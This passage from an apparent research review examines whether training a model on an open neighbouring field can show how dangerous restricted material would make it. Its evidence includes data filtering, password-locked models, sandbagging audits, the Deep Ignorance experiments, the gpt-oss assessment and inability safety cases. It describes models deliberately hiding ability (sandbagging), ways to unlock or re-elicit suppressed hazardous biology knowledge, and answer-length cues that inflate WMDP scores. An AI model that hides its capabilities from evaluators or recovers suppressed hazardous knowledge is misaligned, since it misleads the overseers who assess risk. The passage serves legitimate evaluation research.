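| Document filter | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.35 |
| Token filter | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.33 |
| Document filter, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.24 |
| Document filter with DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 0.14 |

The token filter did more than twice as much damage as the document filter in both fields, so the two filters' ratios are nearly the same. This also holds at the other three model sizes. RMU's ratio was between 0.20 and 0.27 at every size. DETER's fell steadily from 0.26 in the smallest model to 0.14 in the largest.

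### What the filters delete besides medicine

Performance in biology may have dropped because biology depends on medical knowledge, which is the effect an evaluator cares about. The drop could also be a filtering error, if the filter deleted biology pages along with the medical ones.

The filter made many errors of this kind. Glarou and Jaggi set it to catch nearly all medical pages, and on a test sample it caught 99% of them, but only 45% of the pages it removed were medical. They had labelled molecular biology, the biology of organisms and veterinary medicine as non-medical, but pages on those subjects resemble medical pages more than history pages do, so many of the other 55% were probably biology.

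If so, 0.35 overstates how much biology depends on medicine. DETER offers a rough check because it targets a narrower set of pages, about 94% of which were medical. At 1.03 billion parameters, adding DETER to the document filter raised medical loss by a further 2.82 and biology loss by only 0.15, a ratio of about 0.05. The same calculation gives 0.20, 0.15 and 0.09 for the three smaller models. In the larger models, DETER could therefore greatly raise medical loss with very little effect on biology. The check is imperfect because a model that has learned to do badly on medical pages may still have the knowledge that the two fields share, while a model that never read those pages would not.

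Measured by loss on raw text, however, removing medicine hurt biology more than it hurt medicine. In a model with 113 million parameters, the document filter raised the loss on bioRxiv biology abstracts 1.29 times as much as it raised the loss on PubMed medical articles. With a different optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), the ratio was 1.41.

Deleted biology pages could explain part of this, and so could the choice of text. A journal article contains a lot of ordinary academic prose, which a model can predict without knowing any medicine, whereas an abstract uses many specialist terms in a few sentences. In the largest model, the document filter raised PubMed loss by only 0.21, against 1.27 for answers to medical questions, and dividing by such a small number makes the spillover ratio large. Whatever the reason, a spillover ratio is hard to interpret without knowing which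 test produced it.

### Predicting medical text and answering medical questions

Glarou and Jaggi also measured how much medical text a filtered model needs to catch up. They trained it further on PubMed articles until it predicted unseen articles as well as the unfiltered model did. The 521-million-parameter model caught up after about 120,000 tokens, compared with about 10 billion in its pretraining.

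The filtered model did not recover on medical questions. Its medical task loss was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before this training and 1.54 above it afterwards. The two smaller models with published figures also caught up on PubMed text without improving on medical questions. The filtered models probably matched the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed text by learning the style of journal articles, without learning much medicine. That style is rare on educational web pages, and the unfiltered model had little training on it either.

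The 30-fold and 7,000-fold slowdowns also come from loss on PubMed articles, so they describe how well a model predicts medical writing. Rathi and Radford point out that text loss favours their token filter, since the filter directly stops the model from learning to predict medical tokens. They used exams and open questions as a fairer test. Those also showed a large drop in ability, so the broad conclusion holds, but the size of the slowdown is a poor guide to the size of that drop.

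In the same runs, a little medical text made the 521-million-parameter model's biology answers worse. While the model was catching up on PubMed, its biology task loss rose from 0.42 above the unfiltered model's to 0.66 above. This resembles the forgetting in Yue and colleagues' small models. But Glarou and Jaggi chose settings to restore PubMed performance as fast as possible, and slower training might have done less damage.

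### Removing a field and adding one

The harm to biology from removing medicine doesn't measure how much medicine gains from biology. An evaluator who trains a model on biology, the neighbouring field, and wants to know about medicine, the target, needs the effect of biology on medicine, but the spillover ratio measures the effect of medicine on biology. Yang and colleagues' four-field experiment showed how much the effects in the two directions can differ.

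Even when we measure only how medicine affects biology, removing medical texts from training and adding them can give different answers. Suppose that biology and medical texts both explain how cells divide. A model trained without the medical texts still learns about cell division from the biology texts, so removing the medical texts seems to have no effect. But a model that had read neither would gain a lot from the medical texts. In this case, the removal experiment understates how much the two fields share.

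Another problem arises when a question needs one fact from each field. A model that knows biology but no medicine gets the question wrong, so biology appears to contribute nothing to its exam score. But when it is then taught medicine, it improves faster than a model that starts with neither field. An evaluator worried about what a model could do after further training would want to know about its biology knowledge.

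In the notation of the retention ratio, the filtered model gives $S_N$ and the unfiltered model gives a value close to $S_T$, although it has also read the neighbouring field. A third model, trained without either field, would give $S_0$, but neither Rathi and Radford nor Glarou and Jaggi trained one. Chance level can replace $S_0$ on exams, but loss has no equivalent baseline. Without $S_0$, we can't tell how much of a filtered model's ability to predict medical text came from biology.

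### Biology taken out of Wikipedia, with and without its neighbours

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did train the third model, though the field they left out was biology. They trained models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, whose own software sorts articles by topic. For one model, they removed only the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text. For another, they also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. Both trained for as long as the unfiltered model, with more text on other topics replacing the removed articles.

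They report a compute penalty, which is the compute slowdown written as a percentage. If an unfiltered model could reach the filtered model's loss with 5% of the compute, the penalty is 95%, or a 20-fold slowdown. A negative penalty means the filtered model did better than the unfiltered one.

| Model | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology articles removed | 95% | 7% | −10% |
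| Biology and its neighbours removed | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Biology localised and deleted | 99% | 38% | +5% |

The biology column is a fairly direct test of whether neighbouring fields can replace a missing one. With biology filtered out but all the medicine, chemistry and earth science articles kept, the model predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model trained with 5% of the compute. When those articles were also removed, it matched an unfiltered model trained with 4%.

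These numbers give an approximate retention ratio. Loss falls roughly in step with the logarithm of compute, so the gain from the neighbours is about $\ln(5/4)$ and the gain from reading everything, biology included, is about $\ln(100/4)$:

$$R \approx \frac{\ln(5/4)}{\ln(100/4)} = \frac{0.22}{3.22} \approx 0.07.$$

The published penalties are rounded to whole percentages, so the value could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.13 from rounding alone. Articles in the neighbouring fields also contain some biology, so part of this small gain may come from biology itself.

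Removing the biology articles produced a penalty of only 7% in the neighbouring fields. Removing the neighbours' own articles as well raised the penalty to 67%. On the same logarithmic scale, the first penalty is about 0.07 of the second, much lower than the 0.35 from the medical filter. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because they have different denominators and the Wikipedia filter removed less than a fifth as much text as the medical filter.

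The third row of the table comes from a method that Shilov and colleagues call selective gradient masking. Before training, they set aside a small part of the network and let biology articles change only that part. After training, they set that part's weights to zero. The model was trained on every article on medicine, chemistry and earth science, yet its penalty on those subjects was 38%, compared with 7% when they left out the biology articles instead.

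One explanation is that the fields share more knowledge than the 7% indicates. A model that never reads the biology articles can still learn the shared material from medical ones, so it loses little. With masking, related knowledge seems to end up in the reserved part of the network even when it comes from articles without a biology label. Shilov and colleagues saw this in a separate experiment with English and Spanish stories, where unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the part reserved for Spanish. Deleting that part then removes the shared material, whichever articles it came from. Some of the 38% may be a side effect of the method, but its penalty on general knowledge was only 5%.

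They also tested whether training on the neighbouring fields made biology easier to learn later. They trained both filtered models further on an even mixture of biology and other articles until each matched the unfiltered model on biology. The model trained on the neighbouring fields needed about 85 million tokens of biology, and the other needed about 92 million. The difference is at most 8% and possibly zero, because every result they report for this test is a multiple of 25 training steps and the two models were 25 steps apart.

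Both amounts are hundreds of times larger than the 120,000 tokens that restored PubMed performance. Every model had trained on Wikipedia articles from the start, so catching up meant learning the biology rather than a new style. But the experiment measured only loss, on one encyclopaedia and at one small model size. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for meaningful results on tests such as WMDP, so the experiment doesn't show whether the neighbouring fields would have helped a model answer biology questions.

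## New knowledge or ability the model already had

After a model trains on one field, its score in another can rise because it learned something new or because the training brought out an ability it already had but wasn't using. In the second case, the gain is little evidence of how much the two fields share, since training on almost anything might have had the same effect.

The score alone doesn't show whether training gave the model new knowledge or brought out an ability it already had. Some researchers have therefore built models for which they know the answer in advance, either by hiding an ability in the model or by keeping the relevant text out of pretraining.

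### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to hide an ability. Each model learned to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the good answers through further training without the password.

By one definition, a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt gets good answers from it. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability. For example, it may ask the model to translate like a professional, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. A password-locked model, which answers well only when the prompt contains a password, has the ability by this definition, but a tester who doesn't know the password sees only weak answers.

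The researchers used four main tasks, each with a locked model of about 7 billion parameters. The demonstrations were correct worked answers, and they used separate problems for locking, recovery and testing.

| Task | Problems | Weaker model imitated | Good demonstrations needed to recover most of the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | 1 billion parameters | Often one |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | 1 billion parameters | Often one |
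| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | 1 billion parameters | Few, but the score stayed well below the score with the password |
| MMLU questions | 15,439 | 7 billion parameters | A few hundred |

Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU took more examples because each answer is a single letter, which carries less information than a page of code and is easier to memorise.

They also tested whether demonstrations from one subject would restore the others. They divided the mathematics problems into algebra, geometry and number problems, and MMLU into four broad groups: science and technology, biology and medicine, law and business, and everything else. They trained a locked model on 512 demonstrations from one group, then tested it on the rest. In mathematics, this worked as well as training on demonstrations from all three groups. On MMLU it usually did too, though results varied by group.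 When a model was locked on both mathematics and coding, demonstrations in either one helped it with the other. Recovery carried over even when each subject had its own password, although those models were less thoroughly locked from the start. The paper plots these scores but doesn't tabulate them, so it is hard to say exactly how much they varied.

The MMLU result is a clear case of training releasing an ability the model already had. A choice among four letters carries at most 2 bits of information, so 512 correct letters carry at most 1,024 bits, or 128 bytes. That is far too little to teach a model law, and the letters came from questions on other subjects. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the general idea of answering correctly was more prominent in the model than that of answering correctly in biology, so training on one subject brought back its ability in the others.

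For most pairs of fields, the retention ratio was close to 1, meaning that training on a neighbouring field gave nearly the same gain as training on the target field. When the model has to learn the material, the ratio should fall as the fields grow further apart, so a ratio near 1 for fields with little in common is a sign that training released ability the model already had. The ratios in Yang and colleagues' mathematics column were all high, which fits this pattern. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment on Wikipedia, where the model had never read the biology articles, the ratio was only about 0.07.

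Locked models recovered less of their ability when trained on poor demonstrations. When the researchers trained them on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, their scores ended above Llama's own but often far below their scores with the password. The researchers also trained on a few answers from the model that the locked model had learned to imitate. These answers should have taught it nothing, but accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Training on bad answers can therefore raise a model's score if the model already has the ability.

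Reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability in coding and in explaining errors, provided some of the weak answers were right. It did much worse in mathematics when the imitated model had 1 billion parameters, because that model almost never solved a problem.

### How far the result carries over

The locked models may have been unusually easy to unlock. The researchers had trained each one on the strong answers shortly before, so good behaviour was probably easier to bring out than an ability picked up in pretraining and never practised. In a small experiment with 18-million-parameter models and made-up functions, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked afterwards, though still only a small number.

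Later researchers have been cautious about the method for the same reason. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team tried to detect models that another team had trained to underperform. The paper warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adds that a low score may mean the model has lost the ability, in which case the knowledge researchers are trying to recover is no longer there.

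Results from password-locked models are good evidence that a few demonstrations from an open field can reveal a hidden ability in a closed one. But when demonstrations fail to raise a score, the model may lack the ability or the method may be too weak. Telling these apart requires a model that is known to lack the knowledge.

### Models that never read the material

O'Brien and colleagues built such models for *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025; ICLR 2026). They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text. One trained on the full text, and the others trained on text from which a filter had removed documents on topics close to hazardous biology. All of them trained on the same number of tokens.

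The filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000 specialist terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. The "strong" filter also removed 9.36% of the documents in the final phase, which had more scientific text. The "weak" filter removed only 4.96% of the documents in that phase, because a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored those it judged to be general biology. Extra documents of the approved kind replaced the removed ones, which kept the amount of science in the training text about the same.

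On test samples, the list of terms caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but 42% to 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The models' training data therefore also lost a good deal of ordinary text, much of it presumably biology or medicine.

The table gives the scores in per cent. The rows for WMDP-Bio use four versions of the test, which the next part explains.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
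|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all 1,273 questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| WMDP-Bio, 405 questions with guessable answers | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| WMDP-Bio, the other 868 questions | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP-Bio, answers scored one at a time (1,076 questions) | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

(The scores on the 868 questions differ by up to 0.7 points between different tables in the paper.)

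The filters lowered every WMDP-Bio score and barely changed the general scores. The strong filter's 1.7-point loss on MMLU is small but probably not due to chance, given how many questions the test has. MMLU stayed level with the weak filter.

O'Brien and colleagues tested school and college biology with the two biology sections of MMLU and plotted the results with the other general tests. They describe the filters' effect on general ability as minor. The biology sections are small enough that a loss of a few points could go unnoticed. Even so, the effect is milder than that of removing medicine. The studies removed different fields and used different tests, but the replacement text is a likely reason too. The weak filter replaced some of the lost documents with general biology, whereas Glarou and Jaggi replaced medical pages with text on any subject.

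### How to score on WMDP-Bio without knowing the answer

How much knowledge of the target the filtered models appear to have depends on the version of the test. Chance is 25% on all four versions. On the full test, the model with the weak filter scored 16 points above chance and the unfiltered model scored 28 points above. The weakly filtered model therefore appears to have kept more than half of the knowledge, which it could only have got from general biology and from documents the filter missed. When the researchers scored the answers one at a time, it had kept about a sixth, and the model with the strong filter had kept none.

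The full test is easier than it looks because the correct answer is often the longest. Question writers tend to make the right answer precise and complete, and to spend less effort on the wrong ones. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, which is higher than either filtered model's score and only 7 points below the unfiltered model's.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions. On the rest it uses the longest-answer rule a share $u$ of the time and otherwise guesses. If the rule works equally well on every question, its score is

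$$S = k + (1-k)\,\big[\,0.46u + 0.25(1-u)\,\big].$$

A model that knows nothing ($k = 0$) scores 25% if it never uses the rule and 35.5% if it uses the rule half the time, a gain of more than 10 points without learning any facts. The same model would match the weak filter's 41.2% by using the rule about three times in four. If the unfiltered model used the rule equally often, it would need to know only about 20% of the answers to reach 52.8%. Nobody has shown that the models used this particular rule, and the options contain other cues, but the scores are compatible with it.

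O'Brien and colleagues made two versions of the test to reduce the problem. For the cleaned version, they gave three larger models each question's four answer options without the question itself. The models picked the right answer 55%, 51% and 50% of the time. The researchers then removed the 405 questions, nearly a third of the test, that all three models got right. One of the three, Llama 3.3, had finished training before WMDP was published, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test.

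Cleaning didn't remove every cue. Based on the published figures, the same three models would get about 34%, 29% and 27% of the remaining 868 questions right from the answer options alone. The filtered models' scores of 34% and 35% are clearly above chance on that many questions, but they are no better than the best of these options-only scores, so they are weak evidence of knowledge.

The 405 removed questions also test some knowledge. The filters that took biology out of the training text cut scores on these questions by 24 and 17 points, much more than on the others. If length and style were the only clues, the filters should have made little difference. A model that knows some biology can probably recognise a true statement among three false ones, even without the question. Calling these questions shortcuts is therefore partly misleading, and dropping them leaves some real knowledge unmeasured.

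The other version never shows the model the options together. The researchers give it the question, measure the probability it assigns to each possible answer, adjusted for length, and count the highest as its choice. The model therefore can't choose by comparing the options' lengths or ruling out odd ones. The researchers left out questions that don't work this way, such as those with "both A and C" as an option, which reduced the test to 1,076 questions.

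This version is much harder for every model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary open model, fell from 72.4% on the full test to 46.3%. Some of that drop must come from real knowledge that is hard to show without seeing the options. The change also affects comparisons between models. Gemma 3 4B scored 61.0% on the full test against the unfiltered model's 52.8%, but the two were level at 36% when answers were scored one at a time.

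Because this effect is so large, a transfer gain on the ordinary WMDP-Bio test could be mostly better guessing. Training on a neighbouring field might teach a model to read technical options more carefully, much as Yang and colleagues' training seems to have taught their model to give a readable answer on GPQA. If so, the gain should be much smaller when each answer option is scored separately, which takes little extra work to check.

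### Unrelated text, false text and the proxy papers

O'Brien and colleagues also trained their finished models further, and compared the filtered models with ones that had been trained on all the data and then had the knowledge suppressed. The suppression method, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes text on a chosen subject. The suppressed models scored even lower than the filtered ones on the multiple-choice versions of WMDP-Bio, so an evaluator looking only at those scores would have concluded that the suppressed models knew less.

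Training on general Wikipedia articles quickly raised the suppressed models' scores but did not change the filtered models' scores. The articles had nothing to do with the tested subject, so they couldn't have taught the suppressed models the answers. Those models must already have had the knowledge, while the filtered models had none to recover.

This comparison separates the release of existing ability from new learning more cleanly than any other in this literature. It needs no material from the target field, and the unrelated text controls for everything that further training changes apart from knowledge. Finding no change is informative only if the same training can bring out hidden knowledge. It did so in the suppressed models, at least for one kind of hiding.

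O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models on 305 million tokens from the proxy papers. These are about 24,000 biology papers that the WMDP developers had labelled as close to the hazardous kind, including those that specialists used to write the test questions. Every model's score rose. The suppressed models returned to the unfiltered model's level early in this training, but the filtered models were still noticeably below it at the end.

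One would expect a slow, incomplete rise from a model that has to learn the subject. But the comparison is limited because the 305 million tokens were only about one part in 1,800 of what each model read in pretraining. The researchers don't expect filtering to hold up against an unlimited supply of good data. They also say that somebody who had got this far could easily train for longer, given enough good text.

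The third kind of text falls between the other two and produced an unexpected result. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rewrite the proxy papers to make them wrong. One set contained errors a non-expert wouldn't notice. The other kept the subject of each paragraph but replaced its content with school-level cell biology, jumbled until it was nearly nonsense. The researchers mixed these documents into the final phase of pretraining for filtered models, hoping that false beliefs would make the true facts harder to learn later.

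The false documents seemed to slow later learning a little when it was measured by multiple choice, but on the other evaluations they were more likely to raise the models' scores than to lower them. The researchers had thought that wrong biology couldn't teach correct facts. They suspect that the "biology-flavored" text made the models more familiar with the field's concepts, and that this let them exploit cues in the tests.

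A model that has seen little of a field's vocabulary may choose more or less at random because every option is equally unfamiliar. After training on thousands of pages that use that vocabulary, it can tell which options are well formed and which go with the words in the question. It could then use cues that were already in the test. In that case, $u$ in the formula above goes up and $k$ stays at zero.

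But the longest-answer rule can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the increases should have been largest on the ordinary multiple-choice test, where the model can compare the options, and the pattern was closer to the reverse. Even when answers are scored one at a time, a model can still prefer an answer whose words often appear near the words in the question, and even false papers would teach it some of those associations. The subtle rewriting was also meant to leave basic biology intact, so the models could have learned a few true facts. The study's results don't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers offer theirs as speculation.

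Training on text closer to the target subject can raise scores more, even when that text is false. A gain from training on a neighbouring field but not on unrelated text therefore doesn't establish that the fields share knowledge, because vocabulary alone may have produced the difference. False text in the neighbouring field's vocabulary would be a stricter control than unrelated text such as an encyclopaedia.

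### What the filtered models could still do

The filters seem to have removed facts but not the ability to use them. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of proxy papers. A filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in its prompt.

The filtered models had read plenty of general biology, which gave them enough background to understand a technical passage and find the answer in it, but they had not learned the facts it contained. This is a problem for inability arguments, since a model that lacks the facts may do well once someone supplies them. But these questions were designed to be easy for a non-expert who has the abstract, so they test reading more than the ability to use information.

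O'Brien and colleagues ran similar tests on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from other developers, one of them trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed. After further training, the filtered model was only slightly less likely than the unfiltered one to comply with harmful requests, and it was much more easily led by examples in its prompt. The researchers suspect that filtering works for knowledge but not for a style of response, such as being rude or agreeing to a request, because a style requires no particular facts and a model can learn it from almost any text.

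*Deep Ignorance* supports this better for knowledge than for willingness, because its evidence on willingness comes from two small models. Its evidence on knowledge is also limited to models of one size, which scored only 53% on WMDP-Bio before any filtering. If a much stronger model could infer some of what the filter removed, it would be harder to tell whether an improvement after training on a neighbouring field came from new knowledge or from ability the model already had.

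## What a neighbouring field can say about restricted material

An evaluator who trains a model on an open neighbouring field and sees only a small transfer gain may want to conclude that the model would stay harmless even if somebody trained it on the restricted material. This is an inability argument with an extra step. In the ordinary version, which *Safety Cases* lays out, the developer fine-tunes the model on the proxy tasks themselves and shows that it still fails them. Here the evaluator has trained on something else, and has to reason about a training run they couldn't do. The argument needs roughly these premises:

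1. A model that scores below a certain level on the target test, the concern level, cannot do the harm in question.
2. The training on the neighbouring field brought out about as much as training of that kind can.
3. The target score rose because the model gained knowledge or skill that target data would also supply.
4. The evaluator knows the retention ratio well enough to convert the transfer gain into the gain that the target's own data would give.
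5. Nobody will later train the model with much more effort, or on much better data, than the evaluator assumed.

If all five conditions hold and the converted score is still below the concern level, the restricted material would not make the model dangerous. Most of the difficulty comes from the retention ratio.

### A worked example

Suppose a model scores 30 out of 100 on the target test, and the evaluator has set the concern level at 50. Training on the neighbouring field raises the target score to 36, a transfer gain of 6 points. With $g$ for the transfer gain, $S_0$ for the starting score and $R$ for the retention ratio, the estimated score after training on the target's own data is

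$$\hat{S}_T = S_0 + \frac{g}{R}.$$

| Retention ratio | Gain from the target's own data | Estimated score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.6 | 39 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 42 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 90 | 15 |

The evaluator sees the same 6 points whether the ratio is 0.7, 0.3 or 0.1. The target's own data would bring the model to about 39 at 0.7, well below the concern level, but to 50 at 0.3 and 90 at 0.1.

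The 6-point gain is also uncertain. If the test has 1,000 questions, and training corrected 142 wrong answers and made 82 correct ones wrong, the standard error of the gain is about 1.5 points. Dividing by the ratio magnifies this error along with the gain, which produces the figures in the last column.

The evaluator doesn't need the exact ratio, as long as they can show that it is high enough. With $L$ for the concern level, the argument works if

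$$R > \frac{g}{L - S_0} = \frac{6}{20} = 0.3.$$

Allowing for noise makes this harder. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about 3 to 9 points, and at 9 points the ratio has to exceed 0.45. The ratios in the four-field experiment by Yang and colleagues ranged from 0.05 to 0.94, so some are above and some below either threshold.

A ratio of 0.05 would put the model at 150 out of 100, which is impossible. Gains shrink near the top of any test, and the evaluator can allow for this by working with the log-odds of a right answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which have no upper limit. Using log-odds changes little in this example, since ratios of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 then give scores of 39, 51 and 87. But a ratio measured in points differs from one measured in log-odds, so the evaluator has to use the same unit throughout.

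### Whether the concern level tracks the danger

The example took the concern level as given, but in practice somebody has to show that a model below it couldn't do the harm. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to defend their choice of proxy tasks separately from the score that counts as dangerous. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an introduction to the method, most of the work in an inability argument is justifying the thresholds and showing that the test results are valid outside the test.

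A safety threshold can look sensible but rest on a wrong assumption about how harm happens. Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro assumes that a model would need stealth at the level of the best humans to cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* offers two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth, so a model with access to similar controls could presumably do similar damage even with a low stealth score.

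The same could happen with a knowledge test. A model might score 39, below the concern level, and still be useful to a malicious person because something other than the knowledge it lacked was holding that person back. Proxy training can't detect this mistake, however carefully the evaluator does it.

### OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss

The best-documented attempt at evidence of this kind is probably OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues could not know what restricted data an attacker might hold, so they trained the model on tasks as close to the target as they could. They found the trained model weaker than o3 overall and concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the biological ability already available in open models. OpenAI released the model partly because of these findings.

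The training tasks are so close to the tests that the retention ratio should be high, which is the main strength of the design. The design in effect assumes a ratio near 1 instead of borrowing one from elsewhere.

METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. One was to train on data more like a test in which the model has to find errors in laboratory protocols. METR focused on this test because it was the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3 was still below the expert baseline. OpenAI added such data on METR's recommendation, which brought the training closer to the target. METR could only propose changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days using obtainable data, so more time might have brought the training closer still.

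METR also asked for clear criteria for the High level, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI first said that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it has internal thresholds registered in advance, but it didn't share them or its reasoning. An undisclosed threshold is a problem because the concern level determines how high the retention ratio has to be. In the invented example, raising the level from 50 to 60 after seeing the results would lower the required ratio from 0.3 to 0.2 without any new evidence.

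Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing. Neither is knowledge of biology, and the gain from removing refusals can't be repeated when the model gets the restricted material. An evaluator would therefore have to subtract both effects before dividing the gain by a retention ratio, or the result would be meaningless.

In cybersecurity, the released model never refused the test questions, and browsing helped it make progress only about 4% of the time. Training raised its score on professional-level challenges slightly, within the margin of error. Supervised fine-tuning and several ways of letting the model try repeatedly added no more than four points. Wallace and colleagues think the model's earlier general training had already provided most of the gains available from further training. Its remaining failures were mostly poor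 time management and clumsy use of tools. This is consistent with the model lacking the ability to do better, but they acknowledge that their training sets were small and incomplete. The cybersecurity set had only 264 challenges, and training on a larger set might have produced a gain.

OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining text and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Even so, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without the halving. Wallace and colleagues take this as a hint that an attacker wouldn't gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text. But reducing the amount of biology text is different from removing the hazardous documents, so the comparison can't show what those documents would have taught. They acknowledge that further pretraining, for example on the filtered documents,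 could produce gains that reinforcement learning did not. Their assessment didn't include this further pretraining, which is the most important test for an inability argument about an open-weight model.

### Borrowing a ratio from open fields

An evaluator can't measure the retention ratio for restricted data, so they have to use one measured on a pair of open fields. This is reasonable if the open fields are about as far apart as the neighbour and the restricted target, and if the evaluator used the same model and method, a similar amount of training and a similar kind of test in both cases.

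Even then, the borrowed ratio will probably be too high, because an ordinary model has already read much of any open field during pretraining. Much of the gain from training it on the open target therefore comes from ability it already had, which training on a neighbouring field can bring out nearly as well. The model has presumably read little of the restricted material, so training on that would teach it new facts. In the Wikipedia experiment of Shilov and colleagues, where the model really had not been trained on the missing field, the ratio was only about 0.07. A fairer open pair would use a model whose developers had kept the open target out of pretraining.

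If the model already knows the neighbouring field thoroughly, training on it again adds nothing, so the transfer gain is zero. The formula then gives a gain of zero for the target's own data too, whatever the ratio. An evaluator could easily mistake this for strong evidence of safety, when it shows only that the model had nothing left to learn from the neighbouring field. A simple check is whether the model's score on the neighbouring field's own test rose. If it didn't, the experiment is uninformative.

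There is some evidence on whether results from one model carry over to another, though it concerns behavioural tendencies instead of abilities. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) trained or prompted models towards one tendency and measured how much other tendencies shifted. Across 237 successful attempts, the median ratio of the side effect to the intended effect was 0.27, ignoring direction. Side effects were larger when the intended effect was larger, which is a reason to match the amount of training. The best predictor of a supervised fine-tuning run's side effects was the same run on other models, with a correlation of 0.71, which leaves roughly half of the variation unexplained.

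This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to apply a ratio measured on one model to another. But an evaluator of restricted material also needs to apply a ratio measured in one field to another, because no model available to them has trained on the restricted field.

Borrowing across fields also depends on knowing which open pair is at the right distance. The distance measures in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* disagreed about which of three open fields was closest to ordinary web text. An evaluator choosing among several measures could unintentionally pick the one that matches the restricted field with a reassuring pair. It would be safer to use several measures and keep the lowest ratio any of them implies.

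In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar problem in experiments on people, where researchers measure how much an AI model helps volunteers with a safe task and infer how much it would help somebody with a dangerous one. They propose scoring every task on 18 traits, such as the expertise and materials it needs, and calculating how similar the safe task is to the dangerous one. Researchers would then study pairs of tasks where they can measure the model's help on both, to learn how similar two tasks must be before its help on one predicts its help on the other. A retention ratio needs the same kind of calibration.

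So far this is only a proposal, with no data behind it. In its example, a similarity of 0.78 gives an 88% chance that the safe task is a valid stand-in. But the curve's parameters were chosen for illustration, and they would give a 68% chance even to two tasks with no similarity. The proposed standard is also low. The main text requires a good stand-in to explain at least a quarter of the variation in the target task, but the appendix accepts a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%. An evaluator deciding whether a model is below a danger threshold would need much better predictions than either standard requires.

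### Steep and shallow fall-off

Suppose the gain falls off steeply with distance and the ratio is 0.1. Training on the restricted material might raise the invented model's score from 30 to 40, which would be harmless, or from 30 to 70, which would be dangerous. An evaluator who can train only on the neighbouring field would expect a gain of 1 point in the harmless case and 4 points in the dangerous one. With a standard error of 1.5 points, a measured gain of 2 or 3 points would fit either. If the ratio were 0.7, the expected gains would be 7 and 28 points, which are easy to tell apart. A small gain from a distant field is therefore weak evidence of how much the restricted material would add.

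A shallow fall-off makes the proxy informative, but it also means that ordinary training in open fields raises the hazardous ability, as it would if training on a neighbour gave 70% of the gain from the restricted material. For hazardous chemistry, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (January 2026) found that training on neighbouring fields closed about 40% of the gap between an open model and an unrestricted frontier model, which is a different comparison from a retention ratio. A company that wanted a better chemistry assistant, and trained for longer than the evaluator did, might add 15 points instead of 6, bringing the model to 45 without using restricted data or intending harm. Keeping the restricted material secret would also protect less, since most of its effect would be available from public sources.

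In a footnote, METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then releases the new weights for others to build on. Reviewers of the gpt-oss assessment weren't asked to consider this case, because the assessment covered a deliberate attacker with a limited budget. But if the gains from training shrink slowly from one field to the next, the start-up might raise the dangerous ability more than the attacker would, because it has more money and better data.

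Developers face the same problem with their own models. If a model stays below its alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that the models it develops before the next regular test will stay below the dangerous level. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objects that some of these abilities also make the product more useful, so the developer will be working to improve them. The safety case should therefore state what evidence would make it invalid. For a proxy study, an obvious choice is a rise in the target score after training on open data alone.

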